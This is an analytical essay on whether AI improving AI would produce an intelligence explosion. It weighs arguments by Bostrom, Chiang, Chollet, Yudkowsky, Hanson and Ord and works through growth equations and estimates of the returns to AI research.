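The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more ambitious argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Thorstad examines it in detail. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add another unit of intelligence.

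Suppose an AI does its own design work, and doubling its intelligence doubles the effort it applies. If recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain each unit of intelligence, stays constant, intelligence grows only exponentially, perhaps at a modest rate. To get runaway growth, Bostrom assumes that doubling intelligence also halves recalcitrance. An AI twice as intelligent then gains units four times as fast, so its percentage growth rate doubles. In Thorstad's account of the model, intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months.

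The argument depends on a fall in the effort needed for each unit of improvement, which Bostrom defends by appeal to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months, then each doubling has added twice as many units as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit must have halved each time.

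Thorstad replies that effort was not constant and that a doubling of transistors was not a doubling of intelligence. By one leading estimate, the semiconductor industry's research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept doubling transistor counts by spending far more. With both corrections, he argues, the record suggests that improvement has been getting more expensive, and Bostrom's own model would not even produce exponential growth.

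Bostrom also lists ways progress might become easy. An AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress, run on better hardware, or benefit from one clever insight by a lone programmer. Thorstad accepts that some of these could bring quick gains, but sees nothing in them to suggest the gains would continue for long. He thinks the lone programmer example is just a restatement of the hope that an explosion will occur. I find this persuasive because the argument needs dozens of good steps, and each item on the list describes only one.

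### Chiang on definitions and plateaus

In his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compares Good's argument with one made by St Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop. Anselm argued that God is by definition the greatest being we can imagine, and that a God who exists is greater than one who doesn't, so God exists. Critics reply that you can't define something into existence. Chiang writes that, in the same way, defining an ultraintelligent machine gives us no reason to think we can build one.

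This objection holds against Good's few lines. It doesn't apply to Chalmers, who gives separate arguments that people can build such a machine. His critics have to answer those arguments.

Chiang also objects that being able to make others more intelligent might not lead to runaway growth. Using IQ as a convenient single number, he imagines someone with an IQ of 300. The runaway argument assumes that this person could raise somebody to 350, who could raise somebody else to 400. But perhaps the first person could raise others only to 200, which would be an amazing achievement but also a plateau.

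The example doesn't quite fit Good's machine. If people with ordinary IQs had built a machine with an IQ of 300, and it were better than they were at designing machines, it could build one with an IQ of at least 300, so it couldn't be stuck at 200. But the plateau might be at 301, which would stop the explosion just as effectively.

Chiang thinks there is already evidence of a plateau among people. Those with IQs of 130 or 160 can't raise anyone from 70 to 100, which ought to be an easier problem. Nor can they make animals more intelligent. Scientists have mapped every connection among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still don't completely understand how it behaves. This is decent evidence that improving brains is hard, but weaker evidence about AI, because engineers can copy a program, change one part and measure the result. They have been making AI systems more capable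 this way for years.

Chiang doesn't think speed would be enough either. An AI equal to an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year, would do a century of work. At a thousand lines of code a day, that is nearly enough to write the 45 million lines of Windows XP. But it wouldn't guarantee the research breakthrough needed to build a more intelligent AI. He notes that James Watson and Francis Crick worked for decades after publishing the structure of DNA in 1953, and that other people made the later breakthroughs in the field.

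Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, however clever, but it takes thousands of people to design a computer chip or a language model, using tools that many thousands of others made. A machine could outdo every engineer individually and still not outdo all of them together. Chiang therefore sees civilisation, rather than any individual, as what improves itself. Isaac Newton didn't become more intelligent by inventing calculus, but everyone after him could use it to solve new problems and invent further mathematics. Chiang suggests that reproducing this process in software might take billions of human-equivalent AIs.

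That number is doubtful. Chiang reasons that only one person in several thousand can get a physics PhD, so you would need several thousand AIs to get one that could. But with software you could copy one good physicist, without running the thousands of AIs that couldn't get the PhD. The disadvantage is that the copies might all think alike. Chiang's underlying point still holds, because Good's argument depends on something that can do the work of an industry, and his premise doesn't include the claim that one machine can.

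### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, made a stronger claim in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the research organisation he founded.)

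Chollet first denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when you average over all possible problems. He argues that each species' intelligence is specialized for its own way of life, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days.

Yudkowsky replies that the theorem averages over worlds with no pattern in them, and ours has patterns. He uses a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *h* heads and *t* tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is

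(*h* + 1) / (*h* + *t* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 5/6. The rule starts with no information about the coin and soon predicts well whatever the bias is, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. A person is more general still, because they can notice that heads and tails are alternating, a pattern Laplace's rule can't detect. Generality comes in degrees, and more of it is useful in the world we have. I think this fully answers the theorem.

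Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language, and a clever human ten thousand years ago, with no writing and few intellectual challenges, could not have done much. He infers that you can't make a mind arbitrarily more intelligent by tuning the brain alone, just as you can't speed up a whole factory by speeding up the conveyor belt. If tuning the brain were enough, he says, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and mostly they don't.

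Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience but denies that it must need a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of accumulated human play in three days. He also says that all human brains, including those of geniuses, are close to the same design. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than average, so we can't learn from his life what such a brain would do. Similarly, studying the cleverest chimpanzees couldn't have shown anyone that humans would reach the Moon.

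Chollet is right about the geniuses. The Go example is weaker, because AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in an exact simulation of the game. A system that has to learn from chemistry experiments or large training runs must wait for the results. Chollet's claim about surroundings therefore doesn't prove that runaway growth is impossible, but surroundings could determine how fast AI improves.

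Chollet also observes that self-improving systems are common. Better manufacturing robots help make better robots, empires use conquered land to raise bigger armies, and science builds on earlier science. He says bottlenecks and counter-reactions have kept them all from exploding. Such systems tend to grow in a straight line or an S-shaped curve, and he claims that no complex real system multiplies itself by a constant factor at every step.

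The last part is wrong because, as Yudkowsky points out, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially over long periods, and every input it needs has either kept up or been replaced. Chollet's case is stronger for science. He judges that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though research had more resources. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames human bureaucracies, which he doesn't expect a unified AI to have. He gives no evidence for this, and harder problems would explain the slowdown at least as well.

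Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree less about bottlenecks than their tone suggests. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to use ordinary computers, progress might be only fifty times faster. By that guess, 95% of the extra speed could be lost, but a year's research would still take only about a week.

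### One system or a whole economy?

Chollet's claim that AI would improve only as part of civilisation restates one side of a debate that Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson, an economist, expected progress to come from many modest innovations, made by different firms that sell them to or copy them from one another. A project that worked alone would miss nearly all of them.

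Hanson illustrated this with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for money to develop a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over the world. Hanson's investor would ask why these tools, of all the tools in the economy, should improve so much faster in isolation.

Yudkowsky thought that a mind was a special case. An AI that found a better way of thinking could apply it at once to every problem it worked on, including how to think better still, without buying anything from anyone. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, he added that humans often don't combine their brainpower very efficiently, which is a reason to doubt that numbers beat quality. In 1999, for example, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game, even though they coordinated their moves online and had four strong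 players advising them.

This is good evidence about chess, where a crowd has to agree on one move at a time. It's less relevant to making a computer, where people can divide the work into thousands of parts and use the best version of each. Even a brilliant person working alone couldn't make a modern chip from sand.

The technologist Ramez Naam gives the example of Intel, whose engineers design new chips on computers that run on its earlier chips. Intel is also, in a sense, already more intelligent than any human, since it combines the work of thousands of specialists with an enormous amount of computing. If a superhuman designer that improves its own tools were enough for an intelligence explosion, Intel should have produced one decades ago. Instead, it produced steady growth, known as Moore's law, and the industry needed more and more research to keep even that going.

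Intel is a sound counterexample to the general claim that such loops run away. It's less decisive about AI because faster chips speed up the design software but not the engineers' thinking. In Yudkowsky's 1996 story the engineers run on the chips, so faster chips make them think faster too. Even then, each new factory would take years to build. His view is most plausible for software, since an AI can rewrite its own scaffold without waiting for a supplier, although it still needs somebody's chips to train a successor.

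Hanson's side of the debate also leaves runaway growth open. He was arguing about whether one project would leave everyone else behind. If thousands of firms all used AI to improve AI and traded the results, no single system would be improving itself alone, but the whole economy could still speed up. (In a later response to Chalmers, Hanson said that existing trends, including rising IQ scores, would eventually produce enormous gains in intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores were rising by three points a decade, which gives 90 points in three hundred years. That might make people AI+, but nowhere near AI++.)

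### Which objections refute the argument?

The halving sequence and the superteacher refute Good's inference that if each AI can build a better one, an intelligence explosion will "unquestionably" follow. In both examples, each generation can improve on the last, but no explosion follows.

Chalmers's argument is different because its conclusion does follow from δ and the proportionality thesis. To refute it, a critic has to show that a premise is false. Chollet tried to do this in principle and failed. Chiang shows that a plateau is possible, so the thesis needs evidence. Thorstad comes closest to a refutation because he gives real grounds to think that proportionality eventually fails. But proportionality only has to hold long enough for the argument to reach its conclusion, and neither he nor Chalmers measures how long that would be for AI.

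Runaway growth needs more than Chalmers's premises. Either each generation must bring a larger percentage gain than the last, or the generations must keep getting shorter despite the time that factories, experiments and other steps take. Bostrom offered historical evidence for the first condition, but the history he chose suggests the opposite.

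## What growth pattern would the loop produce?

The pattern depends on how much faster an AI improves as it becomes more capable. If doubling its capability exactly doubles the speed of improvement, growth is exponential. If the speed less than doubles, the percentage growth rate falls over time, and if the speed more than doubles, growth runs away. A single equation covers all three cases:

dA/dt = k · A^p

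Here A is capability, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which capability is rising. The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent, p, sets the pattern, because each doubling of capability multiplies the speed by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 0.5, 2 if p is 1, and 4 if p is 2.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1. Solving the equation gives A = (1 + t/2)² for an exponent of 0.5, A = e^t for 1, and A = 1/(1 − t) for 2:

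| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With an exponent of 2, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit in before time 1, so the equation reaches infinity at that point. With an exponent of 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units. With an exponent of 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so growth slows in percentage terms but never stops.

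In this equation, any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. From the same starting point, this takes 10 units of time with an exponent of 1.1 and 1,000 with an exponent of 1.001. A loop can therefore meet the condition for runaway growth and still take a very long time to produce dramatic growth.

### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody can look up p for AI research, but economists have a model of how research effort turns into progress, and p follows from it. Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Its main equation is

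dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The other two symbols describe what holds research back:

- λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In Jones's model it is at most 1, because people duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
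- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is 1 − β. Since β is above zero, the exponent is below 1 and runaway growth can't occur. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because it also allowed the population, and so the number of researchers, to grow.

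Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much work AI systems can do with a given amount of compute, and let C be the compute available. The amount of research labour is then C × A, because twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

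Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which is whether the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. If it has, the returns are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For example, if inputs doubled while efficiency doubled twice, r would be 2.

Here is one case on each side of the line. The runaway case uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, an estimate by Whitfill that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through. The slowing case uses invented numbers. In both cases, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

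| | Runaway case | Slowing case |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| β | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| p = 1 + λ − β | 1.39 | 0.40 |
| r = λ/β | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 152% |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.9 years | 122 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. In the runaway case, the equation gives infinite efficiency a few months after the tenth doubling, 4.2 years from the start. In the slowing case, the tenth doubling alone takes 42 years.

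The λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means doubling research effort more than doubles the rate of progress, which contradicts Jones's duplication effect. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, p would be 0.99 and growth would slow instead. So a modest change in a quantity that is hard to measure can switch the loop between accelerating and slowing growth, although constraining λ to a lower value would probably change the estimate of β too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives the same condition and concludes that runaway growth is plausible but the evidence is inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence.

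Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, uses r for the exponent called p here. It's easy to confuse p with this report's r because both equal 1 at the threshold between slowing and runaway growth, but elsewhere they can differ a lot. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.3, p is 1.6 and this report's r is 3.

The derivation also assumes that compute stays constant. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which automation raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. Progress in one field of research can also help others. They find that growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas, even if software research alone does not. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in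 AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning that the simulated quantities become infinite. This result depends on the equations holding at levels far beyond any data.

### Runaway growth that never reaches infinity

In the equation with A^p, all runaway growth is singular, meaning it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this results from the choice of equation. Economists use a power of A for convenience, and other formulas behave differently.

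Whether a formula leads to infinity at a finite date depends on the total time needed for all gains, right up to infinite capability. Each small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed at that point. If these times add up to a finite total, growth is singular. If the total is infinite, capability eventually passes every level but is finite on every date.

The simplest formula in between is dA/dt = A · log A. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which keeps rising as A rises, so growth runs away. But the rate rises too slowly to produce a singularity, a date at which capability becomes infinite. Starting from 2, capability reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3.

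This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each of them becomes slightly more productive as the group grows, in proportion to log A, because they pick up useful ideas from one another. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, preferred the same formula in the early 2000s. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Only a narrow range of formulas gives runaway growth without a singularity, and Ord says that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push a real process out of that range. The range would matter little if progress were perfectly continuous, but it becomes much more important once each improvement takes time.

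### Why generation time matters

The growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, an improved AI can't help until somebody has trained it and put it to work, so growth comes in steps. Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker also grows in steps, though it sounds continuous, because the sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before each new round of amplification. At a distance of 30 metres, each step would last about a tenth of a second. In AI research, the steps can last months or years.

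With an exponent of 2, capability reached infinity at time 1. If each generation instead lasts one unit of time and adds A² to capability, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, and its percentage rate keeps rising, but capability is only 2 at time 1. It also stays finite at every later time, because a finite number of generations, each adding a finite amount, can't add up to infinity.

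So singular growth requires infinitely many generations before some date, which is possible only if they keep getting shorter. They also have to shrink fast enough. If the generations last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all fit into one unit of time. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total is infinite and no date comes after all of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* turns this into a theorem. Growth is singular if, and only if, both of these are true:

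1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up to an infinite total.

Both conditions are necessary. The gains can shrink from one generation to the next, as long as their total has no upper limit.

Two of Ord's examples show how weak the second condition is. A loop in which generation *n* lasts 1/*n* and multiplies capability by 2^A never becomes singular, because its generations shrink slightly too slowly. A loop in which generation *n* lasts 1/*n*^1.01 does become singular, even though each generation adds only 1/*n* to capability.

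Growth without a singularity, as in the first loop, can be far more extreme over any period people care about than growth with one, because a singularity describes only where a curve eventually goes. If both loops start at 1, the first reaches a number with 620 digits after four generations. The second gains about 14 points in a million generations, and becomes infinite only after about a hundred times the length of its first generation.

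The theorem implies that singular growth is impossible if every pass through the loop requires training a new model and that training always takes at least some minimum time, however short. Rewriting a scaffold doesn't require training, but Ord expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks AI could make many of these steps much faster, but probably not arbitrarily fast. The theorem doesn't prove that last claim, which is a judgement about engineering, but it's hard to imagine an experiment or a training run taking no time at all.

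The argument also holds when generations aren't clearly separated. Companies often add improvements as they find them, while several versions of a model are in use. Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation in which the current rate of progress depends on capability at an earlier time. As long as the delay has a fixed minimum, runaway growth is possible, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

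Growth can still accelerate greatly when generations have a minimum length. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each is 10% shorter than the last. With no minimum, the equation reaches infinity after ten years. With a minimum of three months, the generations stop getting shorter after about seven and a half years. Capability then doubles every three months, or grows sixteenfold a year. After ten years, it has increased by a factor of about eight million.

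Ord considers roughly this pattern quite plausible: progress starts at the exponential rate set by human researchers, then accelerates as AI shortens the generations. It settles at a much faster exponential rate once the generations can't get any shorter, and finally slows as capability approaches a limit. Growth runs away only while the generations are getting shorter. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Ord in July 2026, reports that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion at all. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it rules out only growth to infinity.

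The first nuclear reactor shows how much the length of a generation can matter even when the gain per generation stays the same. Yudkowsky uses it to introduce the idea of returns on reinvestment. In December 1942, each generation of neutrons in Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor grew to 1.0006 times the size of the last. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the operators to watch the reaction and shut it down after 28 minutes. The growth was slow because it depended on the about 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release with a delay. If the immediate neutrons had produced the same factor on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

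For the same reason, a falling doubling time doesn't show that singular growth is coming. The doubling time can fall because each generation brings a larger gain, even if the generations are no shorter. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training with rewards. This would help outsiders see whether generations are getting shorter or each one is bringing a larger gain.

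### Solomonoff's artificial scientists

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, described such a loop forty years ago. In Ord's simplified version, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and their speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 story. These intervals add up to four years, so both of the theorem's conditions hold.

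The original version, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), accounts for money more carefully. The cost of a given amount of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, so the halving time would drop to two years once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones. He then added spending on AI, which buys more artificial scientists as computing gets cheaper.

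If c is the size of the research community, with c = 1 at the start, Solomonoff's two assumptions lead to an equation containing c². Growth is therefore singular, meaning that c reaches infinity in a finite time, which depends on the budget. If each year's spending would initially buy as much computing capacity as the entire human research community has, this takes under five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. A hundredfold cut in spending adds only about 17 years because most of the growth comes from the loop itself.

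The weak point is Solomonoff's assumption that the same number of scientists can keep halving costs at the same rate forever. In Jones's terms, he set λ to 1 and β to 0, so ideas never get harder to find. But research productivity in the chip industry has fallen, which contradicts this assumption and which Thorstad also used against Bostrom. Solomonoff also leaves out the time it takes to design a new chip and build a factory for it.

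He acknowledged one of these problems. Costs had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He could see several more on the way, but admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that others would follow.

### Why nobody has to believe in infinity

Solomonoff didn't expect a literal infinity. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. He still thought that growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in those 11 years. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models today expects the real quantity to become infinite. The claim is that runaway growth could describe part of the path better than an exponential does.

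A curve with a ceiling can look almost identical to an explosion for most of its history. If the exponent is again 2, but the speed of growth is multiplied by (1 − A/1,000,000), capability can never pass a million. When capability reaches 1,000, at time 0.999, the ceiling reduces the speed by only 0.1%, and the curve is almost indistinguishable from the one that reaches infinity at time 1. Soon afterwards the two separate, and the curve with a ceiling bends into an S and levels off.

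Human population has followed a path like this. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that its growth rate over the last million years had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. This explains why a 1960 model, which failed within a few decades, fit the past so well but predicted an infinite population in 2026.

An observer on the steep part of an S-curve can't tell from the data how high the ceiling is, because the ceiling has hardly any effect yet. For AI, the ceiling might be a limit on intelligence itself. Growth might also level off much earlier because of limits in silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

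In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) asks why the limit couldn't be at the human level or only slightly above it. He points out that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity known to science are finite, so intelligence probably is too. That seems right, but a finite limit can still be very high. The speed of light, for example, is nearly a million times the speed of sound. Programs already play chess and Go far better than the best humans, so the human level isn't a ceiling for every kind of thinking.

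### The problem of measuring intelligence

All of these models represent intelligence as a single number, A, but there is no agreed way to measure it as one number. Researchers usually test AI systems on benchmarks and combine the scores, but they disagree about which abilities to include and how much each should count. François Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion, has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities, not the set of abilities it has. By that definition, a system could score higher on every benchmark without becoming more intelligent, if it needed enough extra training to do so.

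Even if everyone agreed on how to rank systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are. Chess ratings show why this is difficult. The Elo system is based on a number for each player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of this strength, so it is equally correct to say that the same programs have improved in a roughly straight line by Elo rating and exponentially by odds of winning.

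Whether growth counts as runaway can depend on the scale used to measure capability. If capability follows the A · log A formula, its percentage growth rate keeps rising, while its logarithm grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. Anyone who claims that AI progress is or isn't accelerating therefore needs to state which scale they are using.

Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale. If A becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that the same is true of any two scales where one can't rise without limit unless the other does. So singular growth, though the least likely kind, is the easiest to define without settling what intelligence is.

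The exception is a scale with a maximum. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000. The number of tasks between mistakes grows explosively, while the success rate rises only from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%. If the mistakes stopped, the number of tasks between them would become infinite, but the success rate would only reach 100%. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

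Kelly makes a more basic objection, that intelligence isn't a single quantity. He challenges readers to rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, yet humans outdo it in most other ways. He sees a mind as a mixture of many abilities. Machines already exceed people in some of these, such as arithmetic and memory, and will exceed them in others. But he thinks every design involves trade-offs, so no single machine will be better at everything. He therefore expects an explosion of new kinds of mind that can't be ranked on a single scale.

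He is right that the animals have no obvious order, and this is a serious problem for the ants analogy, which ranks machines, humans and ants on a single scale. It is a smaller problem for the growth equation, where A only has to measure whatever speeds up AI research. As Chalmers argued, one narrow ability could amplify itself. The loop also doesn't require one machine that is better at everything, since many specialised systems could share the research.

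Kelly also wrote that there was "zero evidence" that AI was improving exponentially by any measure, and that only the resources going into it were growing that way. Kurzweil told him that intelligence rises by levels, and that each extra level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion. But counting levels is like counting Elo points, so a steady rise in levels could be exponential growth on another reasonable scale. Kelly also can't consistently claim both that no measure of intelligence exists and that AI fails to grow exponentially on every measure. The second claim is now out of date for at least one measure, because METR's time horizons have since grown exponentially or perhaps faster. Kelly ended the essay by saying he could be wrong and that the chance of a singularity was above zero.

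His objection applies more strongly to what the loop would deliver. Recent models use software efficiency because it is easier to measure than intelligence. Getting the same result with half the compute has a definite meaning. But an enormous gain in efficiency would directly produce an enormous number of AI workers, each no more intelligent than before, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". Even with unlimited compute, AI systems might still be poor at tasks where no program can check whether the answer is good. He regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he acknowledges that there is still no proper model of that process, which is the intelligence explosion itself.

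## Does AI research get harder faster than AI gets better at it?

AI research seems to get harder as it advances, but nobody has shown that it gets harder faster than AI improves. The answer depends on the returns to software research (r). In the simplest model, growth runs away if r is above 1, and plausible estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent runaway growth even if r is well above 1.

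### Harder ideas don't settle the question

In their November 2026 post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had cost more in research spending than the one before. They then estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. This account of the post comes from Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

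In Jones's equation, this means that β is above zero. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate. They also cite two studies that found diminishing returns in software and AI algorithms, one by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) and one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025).

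Yet Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that feedback could overcome the diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Growth can run away even as ideas get harder to find, because every gain in efficiency also adds AI researchers. This happens, for example, if β is 0.8 and λ, which measures how well extra researchers add up, is 0.9.

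Human history has a milder version of this. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and saved them from redoing others' work. Garicano and Imas therefore have evidence about only one side of the comparison, and we can't judge whether growth would run away without evidence about the other.

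### Estimates of r

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use this shortcut, but both growth rates are harder to estimate than they seem.

Researchers measure efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much less training it takes to reach it over time. For example, matching the pretraining score of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, took about 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, when the model was released. That is a 2.5-fold improvement per year.

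Effort combines human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. There are no public figures for how much compute companies use to run AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues settle on a tripling of effort per year. For efficiency they use a 2024 estimate by Ho and co-authors, which is also a tripling per year, so their r is 1, exactly on the borderline.

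Other estimates of algorithmic progress would have given a different answer. Ho and co-authors' figure covers pretraining only. For the whole development process, including the later stages of training, Parker Whitfill and co-authors (2025) estimated a 3.5-fold gain per year, and Ho (2026) estimated tenfold. Hans Gundlach and co-authors (2025) compared pretraining at different sizes and found a gain of 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the frontier, meaning the scale of the largest current models. Dividing each of these by the same tripling of effort gives:

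| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and co-authors, small scale | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and co-authors, frontier scale | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Ho and co-authors, pretraining | 3× | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, whole process | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| Ho, whole process | 10× | 2.1 |

The loop would slow down quickly if r were 0.4, but at 2.1 each doubling of effort would double efficiency about twice.

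The effort figure is uncertain too. Staff counts include people who do no research, so they may not track the number of researchers. If effort had only doubled each year, a tripling of efficiency would put r at 1.6. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than it did in 2024, r is lower than these figures suggest, unless algorithmic progress has sped up as well.

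Total spending is an imperfect measure of research effort because it mixes the amount of research with its price. Compute gets cheaper quickly and salaries don't, so no standard price index fits. Anyone who compares progress with spending, as Garicano and Imas do, has to correct for this before treating higher spending as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find.

The shortcut also assumes that growth has been steady. If AI began to accelerate research sharply, dividing one growth rate by the other would no longer give r, and that is when people would most want to know it.

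### Better algorithms may need more compute

All these estimates come from years in which companies were also adding compute very quickly. That matters because researchers don't usually observe algorithmic progress directly. They work out how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and credit the rest to better algorithms. The calculation assumes that

capability = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. On this assumption, a better algorithm helps by the same factor however much compute there is. Gundlach and co-authors' results contradict it, since progress was faster at the frontier than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues call their evidence conclusive on this point, and give an extreme alternative to show what is at stake:

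capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, from 100 to a million, adds nothing because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. If T then rises to 200, capability rises to 40,000.

In a world like that, a team of brilliant AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful things to do, even though r looked high in the historical data. Estimates of r made while compute is growing would be too high for a loop that has to run on existing chips.

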